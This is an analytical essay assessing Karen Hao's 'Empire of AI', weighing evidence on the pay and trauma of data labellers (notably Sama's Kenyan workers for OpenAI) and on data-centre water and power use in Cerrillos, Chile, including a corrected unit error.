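### The trouble with being "data rich"

Hao objects when governments and companies describe poorer countries as "data rich". The phrase suggests that a country without capital can gain a place in the AI industry by offering its data, minerals and labour. She sympathises with governments that accept this trade, since she blames colonialism for their lack of better options. But she thinks that by accepting, they strengthen the countries that already set the terms. She would prefer them to build small, specialised models for local needs, and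 cites Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages.

Her warning applies even more strongly to data than to minerals. A country that sells some of its copper can still bargain with the rest, but once a company has copied a country's health archive, it may never need to negotiate with that country again.

Refusing to share data also has a drawback, which Hao discusses less. If Hausa speakers keep their data from frontier developers, general models will probably serve them worse than they serve English speakers, and Hao worries that such models push people towards English. Te Hiku lost little by refusing because it had a clear purpose and its own tool for achieving it. A health ministry with neither would face a harder choice.

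### Where the colonial comparison helps

Copyright explains the complaint about payment better than colonial history does, because a copyright claim rests on an identifiable owner, copy and loss. One such claim led to a $1.5 billion settlement with Anthropic. Many of those whose work developers copied, including The New York Times, are American or European and have good lawyers, so they do not resemble colonised peoples. The settlement's exclusion of foreign authors who had not registered their work comes closer to the colonial pattern, because a US rule determined who could be paid. But the rule also excluded Americans who had not registered.

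The question of consent depends on the kind of material. Privacy law already has suitable concepts for medical records and private messages, even where regulators enforce it badly. For published work, the colonial comparison is exaggerated, because people who publish want strangers to read and learn from what they wrote. They may reasonably object to a machine doing so on an industrial scale, but that objection is about what publishing permits and doesn't depend on the comparison.

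The colonial comparison is most useful for understanding a community's power to refuse. Copyright in a recording usually belongs to whoever made it, copyright in old stories has expired or never existed, and nobody can own a language. Privacy law protects individuals. Te Hiku's claim that Māori should decide together what happens to te reo Māori is hard to express in either body of law, but easier to express through New Zealand's history. From 1865 the Native Land Court turned land that Māori had held collectively into titles that named individuals could sell, and much of it soon passed to settlers. State schools later punished children for speaking te reo Māori, which is part of the reason the language is now scarce. A company that buys recordings from one willing speaker at a time repeats the court's method of turning something collective into something individuals can sell, though no state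 forces anyone to take part.

Collective control has its own difficulties. Māori do not all agree, and somebody would have to decide who speaks for them, or for the far larger number of Hausa speakers. A group's veto could also stop an individual speaker from using her own voice as she likes. Te Hiku earned its authority through decades of broadcasting and constant consultation, but a government claiming to represent its country's "data" may not have done the same.

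## Is data work exploitation or a better job than the alternatives?

Data workers agreed to do the work and were paid for it, unlike most authors whose books went into training sets. Some were sorry to lose the job. Anyone who calls their treatment exploitation therefore has to explain what was unfair about terms the workers accepted.

### OpenAI's contract with Sama

The best-documented case is the content filter that OpenAI built with Sama's help. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on payslips, hundreds of pages of company documents and interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers, split into three teams covering sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, labelled passages of about 100 words to well over 1,000. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector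 for such material, which it built into ChatGPT.

The workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. Hao reports that Okinyi's quota was 15,000 items a month, or about 700 a working day. He spent part of his time at Sama as a quality analyst, checking other people's labels, which may explain the higher number.

All four of Perrigo's interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally. One kept seeing a scene of sexual abuse he had read about, and called the experience torture. In 2023 interviews, Okinyi said he had become withdrawn and suspicious of people, and that his pregnant wife had left him because he had changed. These accounts can't show exactly how much of the damage the job caused, but the harm is plausible, and Sama itself paid a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was so explicit.

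Sama said workers could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in groups. The workers said sessions were rare because of the pressure to produce, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual counselling. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material.

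In February 2022 Sama began a different job for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. According to a billing document, some of the 1,400 images it delivered were labelled with OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication, and said that it had never wanted images in those categories and had not opened them. The job led Sama to cancel all its work for OpenAI eight months early. Employees told Perrigo that managers also cited a TIME article about Sama's moderation of Facebook as a reason.

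When managers told the text labellers that Sama no longer wanted to expose them to such content, the labellers replied that the work had supported their families. Most moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. The labellers' reply is good evidence that they preferred the work to what they could get elsewhere, even though it was hurting some of them.

### Where the $12.50 went

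OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, took home $1.32 to $1.44 of that, and quality analysts took home up to $2. The workers' share was 11 to 16 per cent. Sama gave a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, which would be 12 to 30 per cent, but declined to say which jobs earned the most.

The rest also had to cover Sama's costs, which it said included infrastructure, benefits, and the pay of the quality analysts and team leaders assigned to the project. The calculation also compares wages after tax with the $12.50 Sama received before paying any of those costs. Without a breakdown of the costs, outsiders can't tell how much Sama kept, so the share is better evidence of how little of OpenAI's money reached the labellers than of who got the rest.

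OpenAI could easily have paid more, so the low pay is better explained by what people in Nairobi would accept. OpenAI valued the work it received before the cancellation at about $150,000, which would buy 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. An extra $2 an hour would have cost $24,000 and, if Sama had passed it on, would have more than doubled most labellers' pay. By January 2023 investors were reportedly discussing valuing the company at $29 billion.

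### Evidence from other workers

Sama's labellers for OpenAI were a tiny group, and researchers have since tried to find out how typical their conditions were. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2026), Pidoux, Tighanimine and six colleagues, including Okinyi, worked with the African Content Moderators Union. They identified 17 outsourcing companies, ten of which currently operate in Africa, across 43 of its 55 countries. The union also circulated an online questionnaire through its network, and 81 people responded.

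Of the 58 who answered the question about pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less. The paper's text gives 42, a figure that leaves out the lowest pay bracket. Of the 62 who gave their actual hours, 38 worked more than eight hours a day. Of the 63 who described their difficulties, 56 reported low pay, 54 emotional stress, and 52 fear of reprisals for speaking up.

People who answer a union's questionnaire probably have more complaints than those who ignore it. Of the 81 respondents, 67 were out of work, and almost everyone who gave a location was in Kenya. Of the 68 who named an employer, 48 had worked for Sama. Only 21 respondents had ever labelled data, because most were social media moderators. Pidoux and colleagues call the survey exploratory. It shows that the complaints in Perrigo's article were common among former Sama workers who stayed in touch with the union, but it can't establish how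 common they were among African data workers in general.

For *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), Rahman and Sultana spent eight months observing training centres in Bangladesh and interviewed 34 people. Much of the work there goes through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr. Many interviewees saw it as a prestigious technology job. One of them, Habib, learned the trade in cyber cafés and now runs a training centre with five people working under him. Abdullah left a clothing shop that paid $100 a month, but three years later he still rents a desk at a training centre and works at a fuel station for another $90 a month because his online income is too low.

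Twelve participants said that clients paid or treated South Asians worse. One of them described clients offering $10 for work worth $50. Another borrowed a friend's American identity and bank details and said he then earned far more. If his experience is typical, clients are paying for a worker's location as well as for skill, but the study can't show how common this is. It is also only partly about AI, since just 15 participants did data annotation and many worked in graphic design or web development. Recruiting through training centres may also have missed people who had given up.

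Posada's book *Platform Extractivism* (October 2026) argues that platforms profited from Venezuela's economic collapse by recruiting people who had few other ways to earn money. *Deeply Embedded Wages* (Posada, 2024) reports that by 2021 unemployment had reached 51 per cent and the minimum wage was under $20 a month. One platform worker, Olivia, was a petroleum engineering graduate who had analysed oil for the state company until it laid her off during the pandemic.

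Platforms paid these workers in dollars or digital currencies, which protected their income from inflation. But the money often passed through an electronic wallet, a cryptocurrency exchange and a local broker before a worker could spend it, and each could take a fee. Posada found his 38 interviewees through social media and their colleagues, since the platforms kept workers' information confidential. He warns that such a sample doesn't support general conclusions. He did most of the interviews in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so they are better evidence of how the industry recruited during a crisis than of data work now.

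### Better than what?

Defenders of data work say it often pays more than the other jobs workers could get. The evidence varies a good deal between countries.

| Workers | Reported pay | Local comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior Sama labellers for OpenAI, Nairobi | $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax | Minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist, $1.52 an hour | Perrigo |
| Mostly former moderators in Kenya | Most often $251 to $500 a month | National average earnings, $590 a month | Pidoux and colleagues |
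| Platform workers in Bangladesh | No typical figure | Abdullah's shop job, $100 a month | Rahman and Sultana |
| Platform workers in Venezuela, 2021 | No typical figure | Minimum wage, under $20 a month | Posada |

The defence is strongest for Venezuela, where someone earning even $1 an hour could match the monthly minimum wage in 20 hours. The figures look worse for Kenya, but the gap with a receptionist's pay is probably smaller than it seems, because governments normally state minimum wages before tax. The national average is also a high standard for comparison, because most Kenyans work informally, often for less than people in registered companies. A young graduate's alternative may be no job at all.

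However, a job can be better than the alternatives and still be exploitative. A driver stuck in the snow gains by paying a passing trucker ten times the normal price for a tow, but most people would say the trucker took unfair advantage. Philosophers such as Alan Wertheimer call this mutually advantageous exploitation. On this view, evidence that data workers gained from the job shows that it didn't make them poorer, but not that their pay was fair.

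Local wages are an even weaker test in a crisis. When the alternative is $20 a month, almost any offer looks generous, and a company can worsen its terms without losing all its workers. Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, ran a special programme in Venezuela from March 2020 to April 2021, with training, bonuses and a minimum hourly wage. *How do platforms pay data workers?* (Posada, Quijano and Tubaro) analysed the platform's own records of all participants' hours and pay. The workforce grew steadily through 2020, and many people made the programme their main source of income. But Remotasks capped the hours it would pay for, and its criteria for bonuses and sanctions were unclear. Participation fell in 2021, partly because conditions got worse, and the company shut the programme down.

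These records are stronger evidence than interviews because they cover every participant, though only in one unusual programme. They support both sides. Venezuelans wanted the work and left when it became less attractive, so they had some choice. But they had no say in the rules and could not keep the programme open.

Higher pay might also send the work elsewhere. Labelling needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, so a client can move it far more easily than a mine or a garment factory. This is a serious objection to a minimum rate set by one poor country, but a weaker one to a standard that a developer applies to every supplier. OpenAI's contract with Sama was also so small that doubling the workers' pay would hardly have changed OpenAI's costs.

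The union members who worked with Pidoux and colleagues want employers to recognise data work as skilled, pay for it properly and stop threatening people who speak up. They don't want to abolish the work, and employers could meet these labour demands without closing the industry.

### Who pays for the harm?

OpenAI chose the texts and agreed an hourly rate with Sama, which set the wages and arranged the counselling. When Perrigo asked about conditions, OpenAI could truthfully refer to Sama's duties, and Sama could truthfully say that the rate had to cover many other costs. But a labeller who wanted better terms could bargain only with Sama, whose budget depended on a client the labeller never met.

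Economists expect unpleasant or dangerous work to pay more than safer jobs that need similar skills. Sama's $70 bonus was such a premium, worth about 40 cents an hour over 20 nine-hour shifts. The premium reflects the real risk only if workers know the danger in advance and can work elsewhere. Someone who has never read hundreds of descriptions of child abuse can't easily predict the effect, and symptoms may last long after the contract ends. The worker's family or a public hospital then usually bears the cost. If Sama or OpenAI had to insure the workers against lasting psychological injury, the price of the filter would include that cost.

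A comparison with the United States supports the charge of unequal treatment. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by more than 10,000 American moderators, who had also worked for contractors. In Kenya a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who were suing the company, according to evidence filed in 2024. The diagnoses don't show how common the disorder is among all moderators. The American moderators, who had a similar complaint, reached a settlement within two years of suing, while the Kenyans spent much of their first two years of litigation arguing about whether a Kenyan court could hear their case.

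*Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) traces the litigation to May 2022, when the former moderator Daniel Motaung sued over conditions at Sama. In March 2023 another 43 moderators argued that Meta, Facebook's owner, was responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. Kenya's Court of Appeal let the claims against Meta go ahead in September 2024. In a separate case, 30 people are seeking an average of 120 million shillings each, or close to a million dollars (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Campaigners were still calling for compensation in November 2026 (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

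None of these suits is against OpenAI, but they may determine whether a foreign client can avoid responsibility by hiring through a contractor. Another case has already made that harder. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the court accepted jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners sued. A developer that buys labelling in Kenya might therefore be sued there even if it has no registered office in the country. Gathimba also says Kenya's government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs, so the workers can't assume their own state will press their claims.

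### A smaller market for basic labelling

Frontier developers increasingly buy data work from specialists, rather than the kind of labelling OpenAI bought in 2021. Marking another paragraph as violent does little to improve a model that already writes fluently, but a doctor's correction to a diagnosis or a lawyer's criteria for judging a contract can help. Companies such as Mercor recruit these specialists, many of them in the United States. Mercor said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average, at least 40 times what Sama's labellers took home. In September 2025, xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators and said it would hire many more specialists.

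Developers have also automated much of the remaining work. In a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model judges which of two answers better fits written principles, and its choices replace many human ratings. For code and mathematics, a program can often check the answer. In 2023 OpenAI described using GPT-4 to label content under its moderation policies, work similar to what the Kenyan teams did by hand. People still write the policies and check difficult cases, but a company needs fewer people to produce the same number of labels.

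Workers in poorer countries have already lost jobs, though automation isn't the only reason. Remotasks abruptly stopped offering work in Kenya in March 2024. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama planned the layoffs after trying and failing to keep the contract. Sama had given up content moderation in 2023 to concentrate on labelling images, but leaving the most harmful work didn't make its employees' jobs secure. In Bangladesh, one of Rahman and Sultana's participants said clients now use automated tools for tasks they used to give to people.

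These changes weaken the claim that frontier developers draw their essential labour from the periphery, dependency theorists' term for the poorer countries that supply richer ones. That claim was always incomplete, since Posada notes that the United States ranked first in web traffic to data-work sites, ahead of Venezuela. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) argues that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers. If an American lawyer also works by the task with no security, the arrangement looks less colonial and more like a general way of hiring.

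The inequality between countries remains. The better-paid work goes disproportionately to people with qualifications that American clients recognise, while those who labelled the earlier data have no stake in the models it helped to build. The danger for them has partly shifted from bad work to no work, which is closer to the exclusion Adams describes than to a plantation's need for labour. It is unclear how far this shift has gone, because developers don't publish how many data workers they use or where those workers live.

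New rules on platform work will help only some data workers. The EU's platform work directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, presumes that people are employees if the facts show that a platform controls their work. It applies to people who work in the EU, so it doesn't cover Abdullah in Dhaka. In June 2025 members of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, chose to negotiate a convention on platform work, with the final round in June 2026. A convention binds only governments that ratify it.

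Sama's labellers were already employees but still had little power over their terms. A Kenyan court ruling may help people in their position. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that it lets outsourced workers join unions and benefit from collective agreements. But the African Content Moderators Union has been unable to register formally, and Pidoux and colleagues report that the industry has blacklisted several of its spokespeople. Even a registered union would still bargain with the contractor, unless the law or the contract also made the developer responsible for how its suppliers pay and treat workers.

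## Do data centres drain the places that host them?

A data centre stays in place and draws on local water and electricity for decades, whereas a client can move a labelling contract from Nairobi to another city within weeks. In 2019 Google proposed a data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people on the outskirts of Santiago, Chile, and planned to run it for 28 years. Hao made the project her main example of water use in *Empire of AI*, and the book's best-known error concerns it.

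Cerrillos has not lost any water to the project, because Google had still not built it in June 2026, according to Rüsberg (2026), in *We saw a state apparatus completely subordinated to corporate interests*. It is also a general Google facility, not a known site for training frontier models. The local paper La Batalla reported that Google's centres run Search, Gmail, YouTube and cloud services. In GDA's *¿Qué tanta agua usan los data centers hoy en Chile?*, an article from the newspaper El Mercurio, the engineer Andrés Díaz says that Chilean centres are too small to need the liquid cooling used for AI training. A finished centre in Cerrillos might still answer AI queries, since Google has built AI into Search. But the case mostly shows how cloud companies and governments treat a host town, and it is relevant to frontier developers only as far as they build in the same way.

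### The missing three zeros

In a water-cooled data centre, water carries heat from the processors to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. Google's original design for one such centre would have taken groundwater from three wells on the site, according to a ruling by Santiago's environmental court, the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024). Google modelled the effect on the aquifer using a maximum draw of 169 litres a second. MOSACAT, a residents' group, found that number in the company's 347-page filing.

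Through a freedom of information request, Hao obtained a document from SMAPA, the municipal water service, that listed residential use in Cerrillos in 2019 as 5,097,946.72 litres. At a constant 169 litres a second, the data centre would use 5,329,584,000 litres a year. To give readers a sense of scale, Hao divided the second figure by the first, got 1,045, and wrote that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the whole population.

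SMAPA had written "litres" where it meant cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. Dividing the document's figure by 88,000 people and 365 days would have exposed the mistake, since it gives each resident 0.16 litres a day for drinking, cooking and washing, less than a glass of water. With the correct unit, the result is 159 litres.

*Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (Masley, 2025) brought the error to light. Masley heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington and told WIRED that he was "just some guy" interested in how the media covered the subject. Hao told him that the numbers had seemed strange to her too. Her Chilean collaborator had asked SMAPA about the units and got no answer, and Chilean journalists and organisations who had followed the dispute then corroborated the figure. After checking again, Hao (2025) published a correction on 17 December.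 In the corrected sentence, the centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos", and the ratio between the two is 1.045.

Masley praised her for being so direct about it, but four fact-checkers and six months of readers had missed the error in the original sentence. It implied that one building would use about 250 times as much water as all of Google's data centres combined, which consumed 19.8 billion litres in 2022, according to Context's *Google plans second Latin America data center in Uruguay*.

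### How much would Google have used?

Even the corrected sentence gives the most Google could have drawn. Masley argues that companies ask for enough water to run every server on the hottest day of the year, and then use far less. Google's centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had about the same daily limit as Cerrillos and used 275 million gallons in a year, about 20 per cent of what that limit allowed. The figure is public only because the newspaper The Oregonian fought a months-long legal battle with the city, which had called it a trade secret.

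Hao declined to apply a discount because, she says, scientists have not agreed on one and a company can ask for more water once it has built the centre. In Aragon, Spain, Amazon asked the regional government to raise the water limit at three existing centres by 48 per cent, partly because it expected hotter weather.

*Chile puts brakes on Google data center over environmental concerns* (Mendoza, 2024) gives a middle figure of 7.6 million litres a day. This is probably a mistake, because Hao's book gives the same amount, two million gallons a day, for a different Google project in Uruguay. Masley's own estimate for Cerrillos is 3.8 million litres a day, which he converts to 1.767 billion litres a year. The correct total is 1.387 billion, which would strengthen his argument by making the centre look smaller.

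The table compares each estimate with the water Cerrillos residents used in 2019 (5.10 billion litres) and with the amount the wider water system supplied that year (54.15 billion litres). The last row gives the actual consumption of a Google data centre already operating in Quilicura, elsewhere in greater Santiago.

| Scenario | Litres a year | Share of Cerrillos residents' use | Share of the wider system |
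|---|---|---|---|
| Full permit, 169 litres a second | 5.33 billion | 105% | 10% |
| Reported 7.6 million litres a day | 2.77 billion | 54% | 5% |
| Masley's 3.8 million litres a day, recomputed | 1.39 billion | 27% | 2.6% |
| A fifth of the permit | 1.07 billion | 21% | 2% |
| Quilicura's actual consumption in 2024 | 0.46 billion | 9% | 0.9% |

The Cerrillos centre was unlikely to use its full permit, which would have amounted to more than a quarter of what all Google's data centres consumed in 2022. But it could have used more than a fifth of it. Google's Iowa centre, which uses the most water of any it runs, consumed about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024, or 70 per cent of the Cerrillos maximum. In Santiago's mild climate, water use would probably have been closer to Quilicura's than to Iowa's, though the two Chilean sites may differ in size. Even a tenth of what 88,000 people use at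 home is a lot of water for one building.

### Ten times smaller, with a different comparison

Each percentage in the last column is about a tenth of the one beside it. The wider system serves about 650,000 people in Maipú, Cerrillos and part of Estación Central, and its total probably includes businesses. Hao compared the data centre with the town and Masley compared it with the system, each choosing the comparison that suited their argument. Residents who want to know whether their taps will keep running need the system's figure, because the same utility supplies the whole area. The town's figure gives a better idea of how much water the data centre would use compared with its neighbours.

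Neither denominator is quite right, because Google would have pumped from its own wells and not from the utility's pipes. The wells reached the Santiago Central aquifer, which also supplies a good part of the city's population. The better comparison is with how much water the aquifer could spare, and the national water authority had already concluded that it could spare none. The authority restricted new extraction rights there in 2005 and stopped granting them altogether in November 2019, because existing claims exceeded what was available. Google could go ahead only because it had older rights, which it moved to the site. Even one per cent, which may be harmless where water is plentiful, makes a shortage worse in an overdrawn aquifer.

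The difference between withdrawal and consumption also matters. Google's rights were "consumptive", so it could have evaporated every litre it pumped. Households send most of their water down the drain, and a treatment plant can clean it and return it to a river. A litre used in a cooling tower therefore usually depletes the basin more than a litre used in a kitchen, and treating the two as equal understates the data centre's effect.

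The distinction between withdrawing and consuming water also makes the problem look smaller for AI as a whole. Hao's book originally said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The University of California, Riverside, study she relied on gave that figure (4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres) for water *withdrawn*. Power stations take in most of this water for cooling and then return it. The study estimated consumption at 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about 9 per cent as much. Hao corrected this passage as well, changing "consume" to "use".

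### One resident against the approval

Chile's officials knew the aquifer was in trouble when they approved the project. Residents had asked for a formal public consultation in August 2019, but the authorities rejected the request as too late. On 31 January 2020 the water authority wrote that it could not rule out significant harm from a predicted 60-centimetre fall in the water table, and that Google had not shown that a full impact study was unnecessary.

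The environmental assessment agency asked for a clarification, and a week later the water authority reached a different conclusion. It reasoned that if the previous owners of Google's water rights had been pumping all along, the aquifer would be no worse off when Google took over. The argument is sensible, but the evidence that they had been pumping was thin. Owners of unused rights must pay a fee, and the authority had found no record of such payments since 2007. It admitted that only field data could confirm the pumping, and it called Google's hydrological information deficient. The regional commission approved the centre on 24 February.

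The municipality and a group of residents challenged the approval. In 2022 Google said it would cool the servers with air instead, and the assessment agency replied that this change needed no new assessment. The municipality and 13 residents then dropped their claims, leaving Claudia Fuentes Lizama as the only claimant.

She won in part on 26 February 2024, when the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental held that nobody had properly assessed the effect on the aquifer, in a country that had been through more than a decade of drought. The court annulled part of the approval and barred construction until the agency had considered climate change. Google had argued that air cooling resolved the issue, but the judges said the agency's reply on that point did not bind the assessment. In September Google abandoned the original design.

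Hao presents Cerrillos as a continuation of colonial plunder. Officials were ready to approve a foreign company's project on evidence they considered weak, which gives her some support. The ending fits her account less well, because a single resident used her own country's courts to stop one of the richest companies in the world.

### Air cooling and 44 diesel generators

In July 2026 Google proposed a new $200 million plan for Cerrillos. It includes 63 air-cooled chillers, a 120-megawatt substation, and 44 diesel generators for power cuts, with almost 700 tonnes of fuel, according to Parra (2026), in *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile*. In October the assessment agency decided that the plan did not need an environmental assessment, BioBioChile's *SEA resuelve que Google no debe pasar por evaluación ambiental* (2026) reported. The agency's reason was that the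 diesel engines would serve only as backup, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026).

A rule change had made this possible. Parra dates it to 2025, while an environmental campaigner in El Ciudadano's *Community Organizations Raise Alarm Over Google Data Center in Cerrillos* (2026) dates it to February 2026. Most of the confusion comes from the gap between the decree's signing and its publication. President Gabriel Boric signed the decree, Diario Oficial's *Aprueba modificación al Decreto Supremo Nº 40, de 2012* (2026), on 17 June 2025. The comptroller cleared it on 31 December, according to the law firm Carey's note *Aprueban nueva reforma al Reglamento del Sistema de Evaluación de Impacto* (2026), and the official gazette published it on 21 January 2026. In a resolution, the assessment agency, the Servicio de Evaluación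 Ambiental (2026), treats it as in force from publication.

Before the decree, a project needed an assessment if it stored more than 80 tonnes of diesel or had a power line above 23 kilovolts. Now the fuel limit is 1,000 tonnes, and a line counts only if it is also longer than two kilometres. Google's 700 tonnes would have been nearly nine times the old limit.

MOSACAT and other groups asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in August to demand an explanation from Chile. In a letter quoted at length in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones* (Roa Núñez, 2026), they accuse the government of tailoring the rules to the industry. They point out that the decree multiplied four storage limits by 12 to 83 but didn't change the limits for producing the same substances, and that data centres only store fuel.

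The accusation is plausible but not proven. The decree does not mention data centres, and it also loosens the rules for shellfish farms, sewage works and waste plants. The environment ministry held a public consultation and said it wanted the thresholds to predict harm better. The letter also wrongly says that data centres entered the assessment system only because of their fuel storage. Google's 2019 application entered because of its power line. This error doesn't help the government much, since the decree relaxed the power-line rule too.

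MOSACAT's members now worry about diesel spills, exhaust fumes in an already polluted city, noise and heat. Developers are building homes closer and closer to the site. Backup generators run mainly during tests and power cuts, so the danger may well be small. An assessment would have checked that, and could have required Google to reduce or compensate for any harm. The procedure Google used instead relies on the company's own information and does not involve neighbours. In November the campaigners asked the regional government to pay for an independent study.

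Residents have largely won on water, though. Natalia López, who runs the industry association Chile Data Centers, told El Mercurio that no centre installed in the country in the past five years uses water continuously. She has an interest in saying so, but Antonia Berríos of the environmental group FIMA also sees the change and credits the communities that raised the alarm.

### A hill in Santiago and a lawsuit in Uruguay

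Amazon had less difficulty in Santiago. Residents near its planned complex on the northern edge of the city argued that the permit did not account for a high-voltage line the site would need. Reuters' *Amazon's Chile data center moves ahead after residents lose environmental challenge* (2026) reports that a court rejected their appeals, and that in early April the authorities let the project proceed and said any power line should have its own assessment. Amazon says it met the environmental requirements.

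Assessing the line separately weakens the second review, because officials will find it very hard to refuse a power line to a data centre that Amazon has already paid for. The residents wanted someone to consider the hill, the buildings and the line together, while officials could still realistically refuse.

The dispute went differently in Uruguay because it began with a fight over information. After Daniel Pena's lawsuit, the environment ministry disclosed that Google's planned centre in Canelones, near Montevideo, would take 7.6 million litres a day from the public drinking supply, the amount 55,000 people use at home. Soon afterwards, a drought left much of Montevideo with salty tap water. By the end of 2023, Google had switched to a cooling system that doesn't use water and said it would cut the centre to a third of its planned size.

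Masley objects that Hao gives readers no sense of proportion here either. Montevideo's water system supplies about 500 million litres a day, so Google's maximum use would have been 1.5 per cent of the supply, and he expects actual use would have been about 0.3 per cent. That share is small in a normal year but harder to defend during a drought in which the utility could not supply fresh water to everyone. Google's quick redesign also suggests that the company could do without the water.

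### What the town gets

Masley sees data centres as a simple trade, in which a country provides some water and gets more industry to tax. His best example is Maricopa County, Arizona, a desert area that includes Phoenix. Data centres there use about 0.12 per cent of the county's water, while golf courses use nearly 4 per cent. The data centres also bring in 50 times as much tax per unit of water, so they are clearly better for the county if the choice is between the two.

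The trade depends on the host collecting the tax. In Uruguay, Google is building a data centre in a duty-free zone, and a local researcher said it would pay no taxes and employ about 30 people once complete. Google put the investment at more than $850 million (López, *A new data center in Latin America*). On those figures, Google is investing about $28 million per permanent job. Construction employs more people, but only for a few years.

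Amazon says it will spend more than $4 billion over 15 years to build, run and maintain its Chilean infrastructure. Such totals are a poor measure of local gains, because a large part of a data centre's cost goes on chips and machinery that countries like Chile import. The tax the municipality will receive each year and the wages paid to local residents would be better measures.

Lucio Cuenca of the Latin American Observatory of Environmental Conflicts says that most Chilean data centres serve global commerce and finance, which makes them an export business the country doesn't need. Serving foreign customers does not in itself harm Chile. The country exports most of its copper and charges the larger mines a royalty, and it could charge data centres something similar. Cuenca's complaint is much stronger when the host gets neither tax revenue nor a say in the project.

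### Where the electricity goes

Air cooling saves water but needs more electricity. Google's new 120-megawatt substation in Cerrillos could supply at most about 1.05 terawatt-hours a year, a little over 1 per cent of the electricity Chile uses. Like the water permit, this figure is a ceiling and not a measure of actual use. Generating the electricity may also use water elsewhere, though solar and wind need very little. The computing researcher Jonathan Koomey told WIRED that he increasingly thinks this indirect water use should not count, because hardly anyone counts it for other industries.

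The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, roughly 1.5 per cent of all electricity. In November 2026 the agency projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for around three quarters of the increase. Its 2025 report *Energy and AI* attributed 45 per cent of the 2024 total to the United States, 25 per cent to China and 15 per cent to Europe.

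These shares seriously weaken the claim that AI runs on the land, water and power of the periphery. Data centres in the United States, China and Europe use about 85 per cent of the sector's electricity. Chile has 39 centres and the United States has more than 4,000, or about two per million people in Chile and twelve per million in the United States.

Hao's argument does include rural America, where towns also have little power against the companies. But a dispute between a county in Virginia and a company from Seattle is about local democracy and zoning, and colonial history explains little of it. Dry places in rich countries face the same pressures as dry places elsewhere. SourceMaterial's *Big Tech’s data centre push will take water* counted 38 active Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres in water-scarce areas around the world, and 24 more under development. Fengqi You, an energy researcher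 at Cornell University, told WIRED that water use is not a nationwide crisis in the United States, but that new AI centres will be a big problem in places already short of water.

The location of new data centres may also change. Google plans a one-gigawatt project in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, more than eight times the capacity of the Cerrillos substation. Rüsberg reports that the state has given Google a rare licence to buy and manage electricity within the project area, as a utility would. This makes Google's role there slightly more like that of the old company-states than anything it has done in Chile, although the licence does not extend to courts, taxes or soldiers. India also has a huge number of AI users, so many of the benefits could stay in the country.

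### Copper and lithium

Minerals fit the claim about the periphery better than data centres do. Hao names copper and lithium among the materials that go into computers, cables, power lines and backup batteries. Chile is the world's largest producer of copper and one of the largest of lithium. Its lithium comes from the Atacama salt flat, more than 1,000 kilometres north of Santiago, where companies pump brine and let the sun evaporate the water. The Atacama is one of the driest places on Earth, and Indigenous communities around the salt flat have long objected to the pumping.

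AI is responsible for only a small part of this. Most lithium goes into batteries for cars and other products, as Tubaro pointed out, and most copper goes into buildings, grids, vehicles and machinery. The mines would exist without AI, but data centres anywhere add to the demand for these metals, so a server in Iowa can burden northern Chile even though Google has yet to build anything in Cerrillos.

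## Where colonial critics and safety researchers agree and disagree

A Cerrillos resident who has spent years fighting Google's data centre and an Anthropic researcher who fears the company's next model both object that a few unelected executives make decisions everyone else has to live with. Hao came to this view late in her reporting. She says in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* that she had planned a book about separate harms along AI's supply chain. Then she noticed that artists, data workers and Chilean water activists all described losing any say over their future, and she concluded that the industry's approach threatened democracy. Safety researchers who study power concentration could accept most of her argument.

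Colonial critics and safety researchers disagree about what the executives' power leads to. The critics see dispossession that is already happening and adds to older injustices. Its victims can be identified, and a court or government can often still repair part of the damage. Safety researchers worry most about an irreversible loss of control, whether to a misaligned model or to a small group of people. That has not happened, but its victims would include nearly everyone. Critics therefore argue mostly from documented cases and safety researchers largely from forecasts, so each side easily finds the other's evidence irrelevant.

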